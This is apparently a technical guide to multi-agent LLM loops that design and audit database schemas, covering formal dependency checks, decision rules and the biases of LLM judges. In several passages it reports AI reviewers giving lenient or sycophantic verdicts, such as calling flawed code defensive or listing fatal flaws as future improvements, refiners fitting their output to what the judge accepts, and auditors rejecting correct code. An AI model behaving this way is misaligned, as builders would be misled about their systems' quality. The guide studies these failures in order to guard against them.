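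The optimizer grades a design it has just changed, and its grade decides whether the workflow tries again. It is also told to add features, so it may add something the client didn't ask for and then count it in the design's favor. The reviewer has already finished by then, so it can't object. According to n8n, the reviewer validates performance, security and scalability, but the list doesn't include whether the design meets the client's requirements. No agent reviews the final SQL script either, although the template can run it automatically. A simple fix is to have the optimizer propose its changes first, then have the reviewer check the final SQL against the requirements and decide the grade.

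The code that controls the loop can undermine the separation as well. A simple controller stops when the auditor's reply is "valid" or empty, so an auditor call that crashes counts as an approval. The controller should treat an empty reply as a failed audit. If it reaches the limit on rounds while objections are still open, it should hand the draft and the objections to a person.

The last step should also be an audit. The hospital study allowed one correction and no further check, so any new mistake in the corrected schema remained in the result.

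### Choosing models and what they see

SchemaAgent and the hospital study's verifier use a single model for every role. Miffie uses two because one was better at repairing defects and the other at detecting them. Jo and colleagues planted five defects per normal form in a schema. GPT-4 removed 4.7 of the five 2NF defects on average, compared with 3.3 for o1-mini, but o1-mini detected defects more consistently. The mixed pair cleared all the defects more often than either model alone. Those tests used small schemas and planted defects, and both models are now old, so this particular pairing is of little use today. It is still useful to test each candidate model separately in each role, on schemas with known defects.

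The next decision is what context to give each role, meaning all the text the model receives in one call. SchemaAgent's roles share a pool of messages. To keep the tests independent, the QA engineer's prompt says that it doesn't know the outcome of the design. But in the warehouse run, the schema assigned each loader to a home warehouse, which the client never mentioned, and so did the QA engineer's tests. The published run doesn't show whether the design reached the QA engineer through the shared messages or one model made the same guess in two roles. A builder can rule out the first explanation by running the QA engineer in a new call that contains only the requirements.

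In later rounds, an auditor with a fresh context may repeat an objection that has already been settled. Giving it a short list of settled findings, such as the decision not to store old cities, prevents this without giving it the whole conversation.

The architect's reasoning is best left out of the auditor's prompt. The auditor can test a bare claim such as product_id → unit_price, but a paragraph explaining that price naturally belongs to a product could persuade it to accept the claim untested. In the sample exchange from Félix and colleagues, the drafting call ended its reasoning by declaring all foreign keys valid, and the separate verifier call then found one that referred to a nonexistent column. An auditor that had read the declaration might have skipped the check. This is only one example, though, and a builder can easily test prompts with and without the reasoning.

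### Patches, redrafts and extra stages

After an audit, the refiner can edit the existing schema or write a new one. The correction step in the hospital study regenerates the whole schema, so the model may lose parts that were already right. Sawczyn and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-5.4-nano, their smallest OpenAI model. When it revised the list of fields after reading a court ruling, it dropped earlier fields that the ruling didn't mention, and coverage fell sharply.

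Small patches reduce this risk. Code can compare the schema before and after a revision and flag any change that no finding covers. Redrafting the whole schema makes more sense when the architect has misunderstood what a row represents. For example, if the shop's architect had allowed only one product per order, the keys, the quantities and several links would have to change together.

A builder can also divide the drafting into stages. OpenAI's *SchemaFlow* (2026), a worked example for changing existing databases, does this without a critic. One agent turns the request into structured data, a second lists the affected tables and the risks, a third plans the change and a fourth writes the SQL. Code checks the output between stages. In the example, a shop asks for an optional loyalty-tier column, and one check confirms that the plan hasn't made it mandatory.

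Dividing the work into stages makes errors easier to trace. OpenAI notes that if a column is missing from the SQL, a developer can check which stage dropped it. Koh and colleagues found the weak point of MARS this way. The generator followed the diagnosis agent's plan exactly in 97% of cases, but the evidence agent found only 65% of the true dependencies, so improving the generator would have helped very little.

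Later stages can't correct a misreading in the first one, because they build on it. SchemaAgent's QA engineer writes its tests from the product manager's report, not from the client's words. In the warehouse run, that report had introduced a cargo ID that the client hadn't asked for. The ID is harmless and probably useful, but a misread price rule could enter the same way, and tests based on the report wouldn't catch it. The final auditor should therefore receive the client's original text, however many stages the loop has.

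A first version needs only one architect, one auditor and one refiner, with a limit of two or three rounds. If the errors found in the first few dozen schemas cluster in one part of the drafting, that part is worth splitting into its own stage.

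## Checks that need no model's opinion

Ordinary code can find some defects in a schema before any auditor reads it. The checks that take the least work need only the DDL. Others also need the architect's list of dependencies and some sample rows. The checks that take the most work need test data, queries and a record of how the schema meets each requirement, all of which someone has to write. Running the DDL checks first avoids paying for a model to review a schema that doesn't load.

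### Loading the DDL

The first check is to run the DDL in an empty copy of the database that the application will use. This catches syntax errors, unknown data types and duplicate table names almost instantly. When scoring SchemaBridge, Chakrabarti and colleagues count a schema as empty if code can't parse it, so it scores zero. A loop can likewise reject any schema that fails to run and send the error message straight to the refiner.

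A schema can fail to load for a trivial reason, such as the order of its tables. PostgreSQL creates tables in the order it reads them, so Orders can't refer to Customer before Customer exists. Koh and colleagues therefore instruct the schema generator in MARS to create each table before any table that refers to it.

The second check confirms that every foreign key points to an existing table, and to columns that form a primary key or have a uniqueness constraint. PostgreSQL does this when it loads the schema. SQLite, a small database that developers often use for tests, will create a table that refers to a nonexistent one, and by default it doesn't enforce foreign keys. In the hospital study, finding a foreign key that referred to a nonexistent column took a second model call, but PostgreSQL would have rejected the key during loading.

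Both of the shop's designs pass these two checks, because the misplaced price is valid SQL.

### Testing dependencies against sample rows

To test X → Y, code reads the rows once and stores the Y-value that appears with each X-value. If an X-value appears again with a different Y-value, the dependency is false. *CdbNorm* (Piza-Davila, Gutierrez-Preciado and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in a library that normalises tables without being told their dependencies. For product_id → unit_price in the shop's sample, the code would store 10.00 for P7, find 12.00 in the next row and reject the dependency.

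A dependency can pass the test and still be false. In an 11-row table of beers, the library found that a beer's strength determines its region. This did no harm, because city also determined region and the program dropped the duplicate. An eight-row invoice table is closer to the shop's problem. The library moved the price column into a products table, as an earlier normalisation tool had done. The paper calls this column Unit_Price when describing the data and productStandardPrice when reporting the result. A standard price belongs with the product, but an invoice price may not, and eight rows can't show which one the column holds.

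Statistical tests can rule out some coincidental dependencies between columns. *Auto-Relate* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) shuffles values between rows and repeats the test. Shuffling usually breaks a real dependency, whereas a coincidental one tends to survive. In one example, a table of airlines has a "downgrade" column that is 0 in every row shown, so every other column appears to determine it, however the values are shuffled. On a benchmark of 6,414 known relationships from real spreadsheets and databases, the method averaged 0.87 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall, 59% better than the best of 18 alternatives.

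Shuffling wouldn't keep a false dependency out of the shop's schema, though. Suppose the sample covers a year without price changes, so every order for P7 shows 10.00 and every order for P8 shows 5.00. Shuffling the prices would break that pattern, and the test would count product_id → unit_price as genuine. The dependency held for that year, but according to the requirements, prices change. For such cases, the prompt for MARS's evidence agent includes the warning that "absence of a row conflict is not proof".

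### Closures and keys

The other formal tests take the list of dependencies as given. They all use the closure of a set of columns X, written X⁺, which contains every column that X determines, directly or through a chain of dependencies. Code computes it in three steps:

1. Start with the columns in X.
2. Find a dependency whose left-hand columns are all in the set, and add its right-hand columns.
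3. Repeat step 2 until no dependency adds anything new.

The shop's three true dependencies are order_id → customer_id, customer_id → customer_city, and {order_id, product_id} → quantity, unit_price. They give these closures:

| X | Columns added, in order | X⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| order_id | customer_id, customer_city | 3 columns |
| product_id | none | product_id only |
| order_id, product_id | customer_id, customer_city, quantity and unit_price | all 6 columns |

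A set of columns is a superkey if its closure contains every column in the table, and a key if no smaller subset of it is also a superkey. No dependency has order_id or product_id on its right-hand side, so every key must include both. Together they determine all the other columns, so they form the only key.

Searching the data for a key is less safe. Piza-Davila and colleagues' library looks for the smallest set of columns without repeated values, starting from the left. With only the shop's two sample rows, it would choose order_id as the key, so an order could contain only one product.

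Closures also test the primary keys declared in the DDL. The closure of each primary key must contain every column in its table. OrderLine passes in the sound design. In the wrong design, Product fails because its declared key is product_id, and the closure of product_id doesn't include unit_price. That key allows only one price per product, a limit that no listed dependency supports.

### Normal forms

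Code can test a table for BCNF by computing the closure of each set of the table's columns from the full list of dependencies, ignoring any column outside the table. If a set determines some other column in the table but not all of them, the table violates BCNF. The 3NF test is the same, except that determining a column that belongs to one of the table's keys is not a violation. Trying every set is instant for small tables, but a 20-column table has about a million sets, so practical tools take shortcuts.

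The shop's original wide table fails the normal-form check because order_id determines the customer and the city but not the product. All three tables in the sound design pass, but so do all four in the wrong design. Product passes because it has only two columns and, under the true dependencies, neither determines the other. The check detects redundancy within a table, whereas the fault in the wrong design is that it separates the price from the order that fixed it.

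A table that fails BCNF doesn't always need to be split, either. In the earlier table of order_id, product_id and picker, each picker handles one product and one picker fills each order line. Splitting it into (picker, product_id) and (order_id, picker) satisfies BCNF, but order_id and product_id are then in different tables, so no key can prevent two pickers from filling the same order line. A builder may reasonably stop at 3NF to keep that rule enforceable with a key.

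### The chase

The superkey test for a lossless join covers only a split into two tables. For larger splits, code can use a procedure called the chase:

1. Draw a grid with a row for each new table and a column for each original column. Put a ✓ where the table contains the column and leave the other cells blank. All the ticks in a column stand for the same value, and each blank stands for a different unknown value.
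2. For each dependency X → Y, find two rows that agree on every column in X, and make them agree on Y. If one has a ✓ in Y, the other gets one too.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The join is lossless if some row has a ✓ in every column.

(Step 2 can also make two unknown values equal, so working code numbers the blanks. The shop's grids don't need this.)

Here is the finished grid for the sound design, with a plus sign for each tick that the chase added:

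| Table | order_id | product_id | customer_id | customer_city | quantity | unit_price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Orders | ✓ | | ✓ | + | | |
| OrderLine | ✓ | ✓ | + | + | ✓ | ✓ |

The OrderLine and Orders rows agree on order_id, so OrderLine gets a tick for customer_id. Both rows then agree with Customer on customer_id, so they get ticks for city. The OrderLine row is now complete, so the design passes.

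The wrong design has four tables, and its grid stops short:

| Table | order_id | product_id | customer_id | customer_city | quantity | unit_price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Orders | ✓ | | ✓ | + | | |
| OrderLine | ✓ | ✓ | + | + | ✓ | |
| Product | | ✓ | | | | ✓ |

The OrderLine row needs a tick for unit_price, and only the Product row has one. The third dependency could copy that tick to the OrderLine row only if the two rows matched on both order_id and product_id, but Product has no order_id. No row is complete, so the split loses information.

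The unfinished grid also shows how to construct an example of the loss: take the OrderLine values from one order and the Product values from another order for the same product. The shop's sample rows are such a case. Suppose code splits them between the two tables, without enforcing the primary key on Product, and joins the tables again:

| order_id | product_id | quantity | unit_price | In the original data? |
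|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P7 | 2 | 10.00 | Yes |
| 1 | P7 | 2 | 12.00 | No |
| 2 | P7 | 1 | 10.00 | No |
| 2 | P7 | 1 | 12.00 | Yes |

Two order lines have become four, and nobody can tell which price each customer agreed to. Enforcing the primary key would prevent the extra rows, but only by limiting Product to one of the two prices.

### When the list of dependencies is wrong

Now suppose the architect lists product_id → unit_price, treating price as dependent only on the product. The closure of product_id then includes unit_price, so Product's primary key passes. In the chase, OrderLine and Product agree on product_id, which gives OrderLine its missing tick and completes the row. The sound design now fails 2NF because it keeps the price in OrderLine.

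| Check | Sound design, true list | Wrong design, true list | Sound design, false list | Wrong design, false list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDL and foreign keys | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Declared primary keys | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Normal forms | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Lossless join | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |

Formal checks are reliable only if the dependencies they use are correct. Given the false list of dependencies, a loop that followed its checks would reject the right schema and instruct the refiner to build the wrong one.

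A missing dependency can leave redundant data undetected. If the list includes order_id → customer_id and order_id → customer_city but omits customer_id → customer_city, a table containing all three columns passes every test. The shop then stores a customer's city again with each order.

MARS has this weakness even though its verifier is thorough. The verifier is ordinary code, and it checks:

- the extracted dependencies against the sample rows;
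- the diagnosed violations against the closures;
- the plan for missing columns, normal forms, lossless joins and cells with several values;
- the DDL for syntax, agreement with the plan, and valid primary and foreign keys.

These checks use dependencies extracted by MARS's evidence agent, which is a language model. DNBench's scoring code runs the chase on dependencies known to be correct, which a live project doesn't have. Koh and colleagues found that 97% of the dependencies MARS extracted were correct, so the larger problem was the dependencies it missed. MARS left 37% of the defective tables unsplit, and even the outputs that passed the verifier on the first attempt averaged only 0.61 on DNBench.

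Human review is therefore most useful when it covers the list, before any of these tests run. The shop's list has three lines, and code can use a simple template to turn each one into a question. A client who can't read DDL can still answer "Does this product have the same price in every order?"

### Inserting data and running queries

The next checks take more work because someone has to write the tests. One is to fill the tables with realistic rows, including some that the database should reject. In the shop, an order from a nonexistent customer should fail, and so should a second line for the same product in the same order. The DDL accepts a quantity of −2, and only the client can say whether it should, since some businesses record returns as negative quantities.

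Many business rules don't appear in the DDL. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) describes an order database whose schema declares keys, permitted values and positive quantities. The schema doesn't specify which changes of order status are legal, how many open orders a customer may have or how to calculate totals. Those rules are implemented partly or wholly in application code and in triggers, which are procedures the database runs when data changes. A test of the tables alone can't cover them.

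Some errors appear only after a change, so the data should include one. For the sound design, this test stores both sample orders, with their different prices, and calculates the totals:

```sql
INSERT INTO Customer  VALUES ('C1', 'Leeds'), ('C2', 'York');
INSERT INTO Orders    VALUES (1, 'C1'), (2, 'C2');
INSERT INTO OrderLine VALUES (1, 'P7', 2, 10.00),
                             (2, 'P7', 1, 12.00);

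SELECT order_id, SUM(quantity * unit_price) AS total
FROM OrderLine
GROUP BY order_id;
-- expected: 20.00 for order 1 and 12.00 for order 2
```

The wrong design needs different SQL, because the price is in another table and has to be updated between the orders. The expected totals stay the same, since they come from the requirements. The wrong design returns 24.00 for order 1, so it fails the check.

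Queries can expose defects that inserts miss. SchemaAgent's warehouse schema lacks a direction column but would still accept an inbound task, whereas a query for current stock would reveal the problem. The published run shows three query tests, which retrieve the total capacity, the loaders assigned to one warehouse and the tasks for one cargo. None of these queries requires the missing column.

A builder can avoid such gaps by starting with the questions the application has to answer. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) does this to create synthetic business data. A model designs a database for a list of business questions. Code then validates and repairs the design. If the design is still invalid or produces poor data, the code returns it to the model with specific feedback, for a limited number of redesigns. The system also records any question the database can't answer, along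 with the missing table or column.

### Tests that a model writes

Writing tests is tedious, so builders may have a model do it. The tests then depend on how that model interpreted the requirements. If it wrongly assumes that each product has one price, it will probably write a test with one price per product, and a schema with the same mistake will pass.

Such tests can also fail a sound schema. Some tests by Wang and colleagues' QA engineer rely on the invented home warehouses. A schema that followed the warehouse client's text would fail them, while the schema with the invented link would pass. Running the tests in a real database wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the tests.

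*FullStack-Agent* (2026), a system for building web applications, relies on a model even to judge the result. The model receives the database's tables, with a few rows, and must decide whether the database contains the data that a test case describes. The shop's design is wrong, but a model asked whether its database contains product prices could correctly answer yes.

It is safer to ask the client for a few cases with known answers, such as an old invoice for a product whose price has since changed. A model can translate those cases into SQL, and code can compare the results with the client's figures.

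### Tracing each requirement

The last check takes the most work. Someone, usually the architect, records which part of the schema meets each requirement and which test demonstrates it:

| Requirement | Where the schema meets it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One customer per order | Primary key of Orders; customer_id | A second customer for order 1 fails |
| 2. One city per customer | Primary key of Customer; customer_city | A second row for C1 fails |
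| 3. One quantity per product in an order | Primary key of OrderLine; quantity | A second line for P7 in order 1 fails |
| 4. Keep the agreed price | OrderLine.unit_price | Orders 1 and 2 total 20.00 and 12.00 |

Code can confirm that every requirement has an entry, that the named columns and keys exist, and that the tests pass. The test column matters most for requirement 4, because an architect with the wrong design would enter Product.unit_price, which exists and so passes the column check. Rules that the schema can't enforce, such as which status changes are allowed, should also have entries that point to the application code responsible for them.

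Code can also use the record to list every column that no requirement mentions. In the warehouse schema, that list would include the loader's home warehouse, but also harmless additions such as the cargo ID, so a person should review it before deleting anything.

### What code can't decide

No test can show that the architect understood the client. *Audited Reasoning Refinement* (2025) includes sample questions for reviewing a hospital database whose patients table has one row per patient, with a single admission date. One is how the design would handle a patient with several admissions. If the list of dependencies gives each patient one admission date, the table passes every formal test, and the problem appears only when a patient is admitted again. Another is whether to split the insurance column into policy number, coverage and other details. Code can look for commas in a cell, but whether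 an insurance entry counts as one value depends on what the hospital wants to search for.

Naming takes judgement too. Code can enforce a style, such as lower-case names with underscores, but it can't check whether people will read a name correctly. If the shop's column were called agreed_price, fewer designers would be tempted to move it into Product.

Planning for growth also starts with a guess. A builder can load ten million rows and time the queries, but someone has to estimate how many orders the shop will have in five years and which reports it will run. A test also cannot show whether the shop will sell in several currencies.

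Redundancy can also be deliberate. Copying customer_city into Orders could speed up a report by city, although the table would then fail 3NF. Storing each order's total in Orders would not violate 3NF, because functional dependencies don't describe sums over several rows. The total would still duplicate information in the order lines, though. In both cases someone has to decide whether faster reports are worth the risk that the copies will become inconsistent. If the total is stored, a nightly query can list every order whose total differs from the sum of its lines.

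## Deciding which objections stand, and how the judge errs

The shop's auditor and refiner still disagreed at the end of their round about whether earlier orders should keep a customer's old city. A loop needs a rule for settling such disputes, and each common rule tends to produce its own kind of mistake.

### Six decision rules

| Rule | How it decides | Cost | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
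| Auditor veto | The loop continues until the auditor has no objections | One audit per round, and a revision after each rejection | Mistaken objections end up in the schema |
| Score threshold | A model grades the schema, and a set mark is enough | One call per round | Good marks for style outweigh a serious defect |
| Separate judge | Another model reads each contested finding and the reply | One extra call per dispute | The judge sides with whichever text sounds more competent |
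| Panel vote | Several judges vote | One call per judge | A shared mistake looks like a consensus |
| Old version against new | A judge picks the better of two schemas | Two calls, one for each order of presentation | Order and length sway the choice, and both schemas may be bad |
| Human decision | The client or a database designer decides | Hours or days of waiting | A hurried person approves whatever looks tidy |

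The auditor veto is the easiest rule to program, and Miffie uses it. In the shop example, the veto would force the refiner to act on the city objection, because a contested finding still counts as an objection.

A score threshold has the opposite weakness, because it can pass a schema that has a critical flaw. Suppose a judge awards up to 20 points each for names, data types, keys, normal forms and stored history. The shop's wrong design could earn full marks for the first four and nothing for history. Its total would be 80 out of 100, a B on the usual scale, which would satisfy the n8n template. A builder can prevent this by failing any schema with a confirmed critical finding, whatever its total.

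A judge that compares two versions of a schema doesn't need an absolute scale. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that judges that score answers one at a time rely on a poorly calibrated internal scale, while a second answer gives them something concrete to compare against. But a comparison can only rank the two schemas. If both versions keep the price in Product and the new one has better column names, the judge will prefer the new one even though the price is still in the wrong place.

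### What extra judges add

A panel seems an obvious cure for one judge's mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found, however, that LLM judges accept valid outputs reliably but miss many invalid ones, and that ordinary voting doesn't correct this. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose each judge rejects 40% of defective schemas and 5% of sound ones, and that the judges err independently:

| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
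|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 1% |
| Any one of three can reject | 78% | 14% |

A majority vote lowers the catch rate, because each judge is more likely to miss a defect than to see it. Letting a minority reject the schema catches far more defects but nearly triples the false alarms. *Beyond Consensus* recommends a tuned version of this minority veto over ordinary voting, but notes that the judges' leniency still limits it.

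The table is also too optimistic, because real judges don't err independently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of several votes from the same model on LLMBar, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the votes always fail together. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for small Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. A standard statistical formula converts K correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

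Effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With five votes and a correlation (ρ) of 0.95, the result is 1.04, so five calls to that judge provide hardly more information than one. At 0.68 the result is 1.34, which is still little gain from four extra calls.

A panel of judges works better when it uses different models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model causes more disagreement between judges than any other design choice. In its tests on sentiment and toxicity ratings, adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and judges beyond the third added little. Varying the prompt and rating scale within the panel also helped.

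Models also differ in strictness. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges marked the same answers. Claude passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 41.7%. The number of schemas accepted by a loop with a single judge would therefore depend heavily on which model the builder chose. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 88.9% of the verdicts, and when two of three judges agree, the third can't change the majority verdict. A builder can call the third judge only when the first two disagree, which gives the same verdicts as the full panel with about 2.1 calls per answer instead of 3.

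### An acceptance rule with three conditions

A builder can also combine code, a model's opinion and measured results in one rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report from September 2026, describes such a rule. Its system, PROCTOR, improves the prompts of other LLM systems, which review contracts and rate the quality of code. One agent diagnoses failures, another drafts a patch to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, approves or rejects the patch. Only a separate coordinating agent can apply the patch, and it also runs the checks and the tests.

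Write S for the current prompt, p for the patch and S ⊕ p for the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the share of test cases that the system passes. PROCTOR then follows two rules:

- Apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1.
- Keep p only if R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

A mechanical rejection always overrides the Teacher's verdict. If results get worse after a patch, PROCTOR sends the newly failing cases back for diagnosis and a revised patch. If the revised patch also fails, PROCTOR restores the last good version.

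The last condition proved necessary. Over roughly fifty iterations, PROCTOR's automatic gates blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved them, but they made the results worse. One cut a test suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi explains that the Teacher reads the text of a patch and can't observe how the patched system will behave.

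The rule is easy to apply to the shop. Let S be the schema, M the result of the checks on its DDL and dependencies, T the auditor's approval, and R the share of the shop's four requirement tests that pass. Moving unit_price to OrderLine passes M, the auditor approves it, and R rises from 3/4 to 1. Moving customer_city to Orders, as the auditor wanted, would add the dependency customer_id → customer_city to that table and violate 3NF. M would then be 0, which settles the dispute without another opinion.

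Without the normal-form check, the city patch would be accepted. All four tests would still pass, because none of them stores two orders with different cities for one customer, and PROCTOR's rule keeps a change that leaves the results equal. A schema loop should instead keep the older version when the results are equal, unless the change addresses a confirmed finding.

A more serious difference between the two settings is that none of PROCTOR's mechanical checks depends on a model's judgement about the task. They count edits and examples, search for forbidden instructions and confirm that the prompt still has a valid format. Some schema checks do depend on a model's judgement, because a model may have written the list of dependencies. If that list records price as a fact about the product, M is 0 for the correct repair, and the rule protects the wrong design from every objection. The builder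 should therefore let DDL errors and failed client-supplied tests overrule the auditor from the start, but let the normal-form and lossless-join checks do so only after the client has confirmed the dependencies.

The order of the checks can also change with their cost. In one PROCTOR run with a hundred cases, the agents' whole exchange used about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that model providers charge for), while running the test suite used about 45 million, so it made sense to test last. A schema's tests are ordinary SQL and finish in seconds, so a loop can run them before paying for an audit.

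In PROCTOR, the agents' shared instructions allowed four edits and three examples per patch, but the code rejected any patch with more than two edits or one example. Wahi attributes two of the 13 interventions, both involving patches with too many examples, to this mismatch. A refiner's instructions should include every rule that the code enforces.

### When to stop, and which version to keep

Most of the systems described so far allow two or three rounds. DNBench provides some evidence that later repairs succeed less often. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, MARS's first attempt failed its own verifier in 1,393 of 2,570 runs. A first repair fixed 354 of those (25%), and a second fixed 166 of the remaining 1,039 (16%). The defects that survive two repairs are probably the ones that need new information. A longer loop also gives the refiner more chances to fit its output to whatever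 the judge accepts.

A loop that reaches its round limit should report that as its own result, separate from acceptance and rejection. The loop in Wang and Liu's *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design* (2026) does this. Before any code exists, an architect and an auditor discuss whether a planned software system can meet its requirements, and the discussion ends as resolved, impossible or out of rounds. The controller also checks that the two roles agree. If the architect has just called the task impossible and the auditor replies that the design is fine, the controller issues a warning and continues. A schema loop needs a similar check for cases where the architect has listed an open question and the auditor approves the schema without answering it.

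When a loop runs out of rounds, it should return the best version it has produced, which may not be the latest. Code can rank the versions without a judge, first by whether the DDL loads, then by the most client-supplied tests passed, then by the fewest confirmed critical findings still open. If two versions tie, the loop should return the older one. If the third round of the shop's loop broke the order totals while tidying some names, the loop would return the version from the second round.

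This requires storing the DDL, test results and findings from every round. The record takes almost no storage and also lets a person see whether the loop was converging or undoing its own changes.

### When to ask the client

Some disputes have no answer in the requirements, and more rounds can only produce a more confident guess. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, propose a way to recognise them. Each agent gives a probability for every candidate answer, and the protocol measures how far the agents disagree:

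Disagreement = H(average of the agents' probabilities) − average of each agent's H

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain. Suppose two agents are designing the warehouse database, and the requirements don't say whether two loaders can share a task. One agent gives a 90% probability to a linking table, and the other gives 90% to a single column. Their average is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each agent's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both agents gave 90% to the linking table, the disagreement would be 0.

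The discussion ends when disagreement stays below a threshold for a set number of rounds. If the arguments are sound but the agents still disagree, the protocol returns an "informed refusal", which lists the disputed answers, the missing evidence and a question that would settle the matter.

Chang and Geng also track how much of the evidence the agents cite in common. If disagreement and shared evidence both fall, the protocol treats the agreement as a sign of sycophancy, where agents give way to each other without good reason. Code can make the same comparison in a schema loop, because each finding quotes a numbered requirement. Their experiments cover mathematics and questions of cause and effect, so nobody has yet shown that the method improves schemas.

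A simpler test works for most small projects. A question should go to the client if no requirement settles it and the answer would change a table, a key or what data the database keeps. House style can settle smaller questions, such as whether to call a column qty or quantity. The question should describe a consequence the client will recognise: "When a customer moves from Leeds to Hull, should last year's orders show Leeds or Hull?" The answer then becomes requirement 5, so later auditors can quote it instead of reopening the argument.

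### Leniency, severity and wording

Each rule in the table except the human decision depends on a model's verdict, and single verdicts go wrong in recognisable ways, whoever wrote the schema. One common error is leniency towards tidy work. Wahi compared a judge's marks for code with those of human experts on a five-point scale. One service claimed memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the service. The judge praised the code's conventional names and style and gave it 4 for robustness, while the expert gave it 1.

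In another case, a code library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a score of 4 and described the error handling as defensive. It had evidently noticed the code but misjudged what it did, so an instruction to look more carefully would probably not have helped. A judge could be just as lenient with the shop's wrong design, because it has a neat Product table with the price where many textbooks put it.

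Polite agreement produces a similar result. When Wang and Liu gave both roles neutral professional instructions, the auditor often praised the general direction of a design and listed its fatal flaws as future improvements. Stricter, adversarial instructions ended the politeness, but on the harder tasks the agents then produced designs whose calculations were consistent on paper and physically impossible. A schema likewise still needs to be tested by loading the two sample orders and checking their totals, however strict its auditor is.

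A judge can also rank defects in the wrong order. One contract clause in Wahi's tests contained a stray semicolon and an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal. The agent under test reported the illegal term, but the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon. In a schema review, a judge making the same error would block a release over inconsistent capital letters while accepting the lost prices. Tying each severity level to a consequence that code can test makes this error less likely.

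A judge can also wrongly reject an objection because of its wording. In one case, an agent flagged a revenue target in a services agreement as an invalid clause, which matched the reference answer. The agent's reason was that the contractor couldn't control revenue, while the reason in the reference answer was that the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge rejected the agent's answer because it lacked an expected phrase. In the shop, "order totals change after a price rise" and "the agreed price is lost" describe the same defect. A judge that compares the table, column and example rows for each objection is less likely to treat them as separate defects.

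Wahi proposes a stricter procedure to counter leniency in judges. One agent lists facts without scoring them, two others argue for and against the work, and a fourth decides. A confirmed critical defect automatically limits the score, however persuasive the defence. Wahi hasn't tested the procedure, and notes that debate can make a judge more confident without making its decisions more accurate.

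A stronger judge helps to some extent. Chang and Geng had two models assess the same responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o judged that Claude responded sensibly to criticism, while the stronger GPT-5.2 judged that it often gave in. A weak judge can therefore make a system look more reliable than it is.

### Order and length

Judges that compare two versions can change their verdict when the order of the versions is swapped. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that, in the LLMBar tests, the smallest Qwen3 model reversed 32% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, and the MiniMax models reversed between 12% and 15%. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones were much less sensitive to order, but order affected all of them.

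To guard against order bias, the loop can ask the judge twice, once with the old schema first and once with the new one first. If the two verdicts conflict, the judge has no stable preference and the loop keeps the old schema. At a reversal rate of 15%, about one comparison in seven would end this way. If the loop asked only once, the result in those cases would depend on which schema came first.

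Length has a similar effect. When the same tests added harmless, generic text to answers, the resulting bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. A revised schema is often longer than the original, with more comments and a longer explanation, and this could win it an undeserved preference. Code can strip the comments and put both versions in a standard layout before the judge sees them, but any extra tables remain, and a judge may take them for thoroughness. The prompt should therefore include a question about which requirement each extra table serves.

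### Reasons before the score

When a judge keeps making the same error, the natural response is to rewrite its instructions. Wahi tried this over six rounds with the judge that rated code. Exact agreement is the share of 54 code repositories for which the judge's score matched the reference score, and average error is the mean distance between the two on the five-point scale:

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error |
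|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of edits did not improve exact agreement. The last change kept the scoring rules and only reversed the order of the output, so that the judge described the evidence before giving a score. Agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a score that comes first can't take account of the reasons that follow, and those reasons tend to justify the score.

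The percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. On 54 repositories, the number of exact matches rose from 23 to 28, and the original instructions had already produced 25. Each figure comes from a single run. The report is also one practitioner's work on contracts and code, using models from one family. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model calibrated against those scores supplied the other 39 reference labels, so most of the test compared the judge with another model.

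Other evidence mostly supports having the judge write its reasons before its verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that most judges became less consistent on clear-cut comparisons when they no longer wrote an explanation first. On difficult comparisons the effect varied widely, and a few of the strongest models did slightly better without the explanation. If a judge already writes reasons, putting them first takes no extra work, so a builder may as well do it and then measure whether it helped.

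### Auditors that reject too much

A judge can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution. The models had to decide whether the code met its written requirement without running it, and they often rejected correct code. Asking for an explanation and a corrected version made this worse, which suggests that asking a model for repairs encourages it to find faults.

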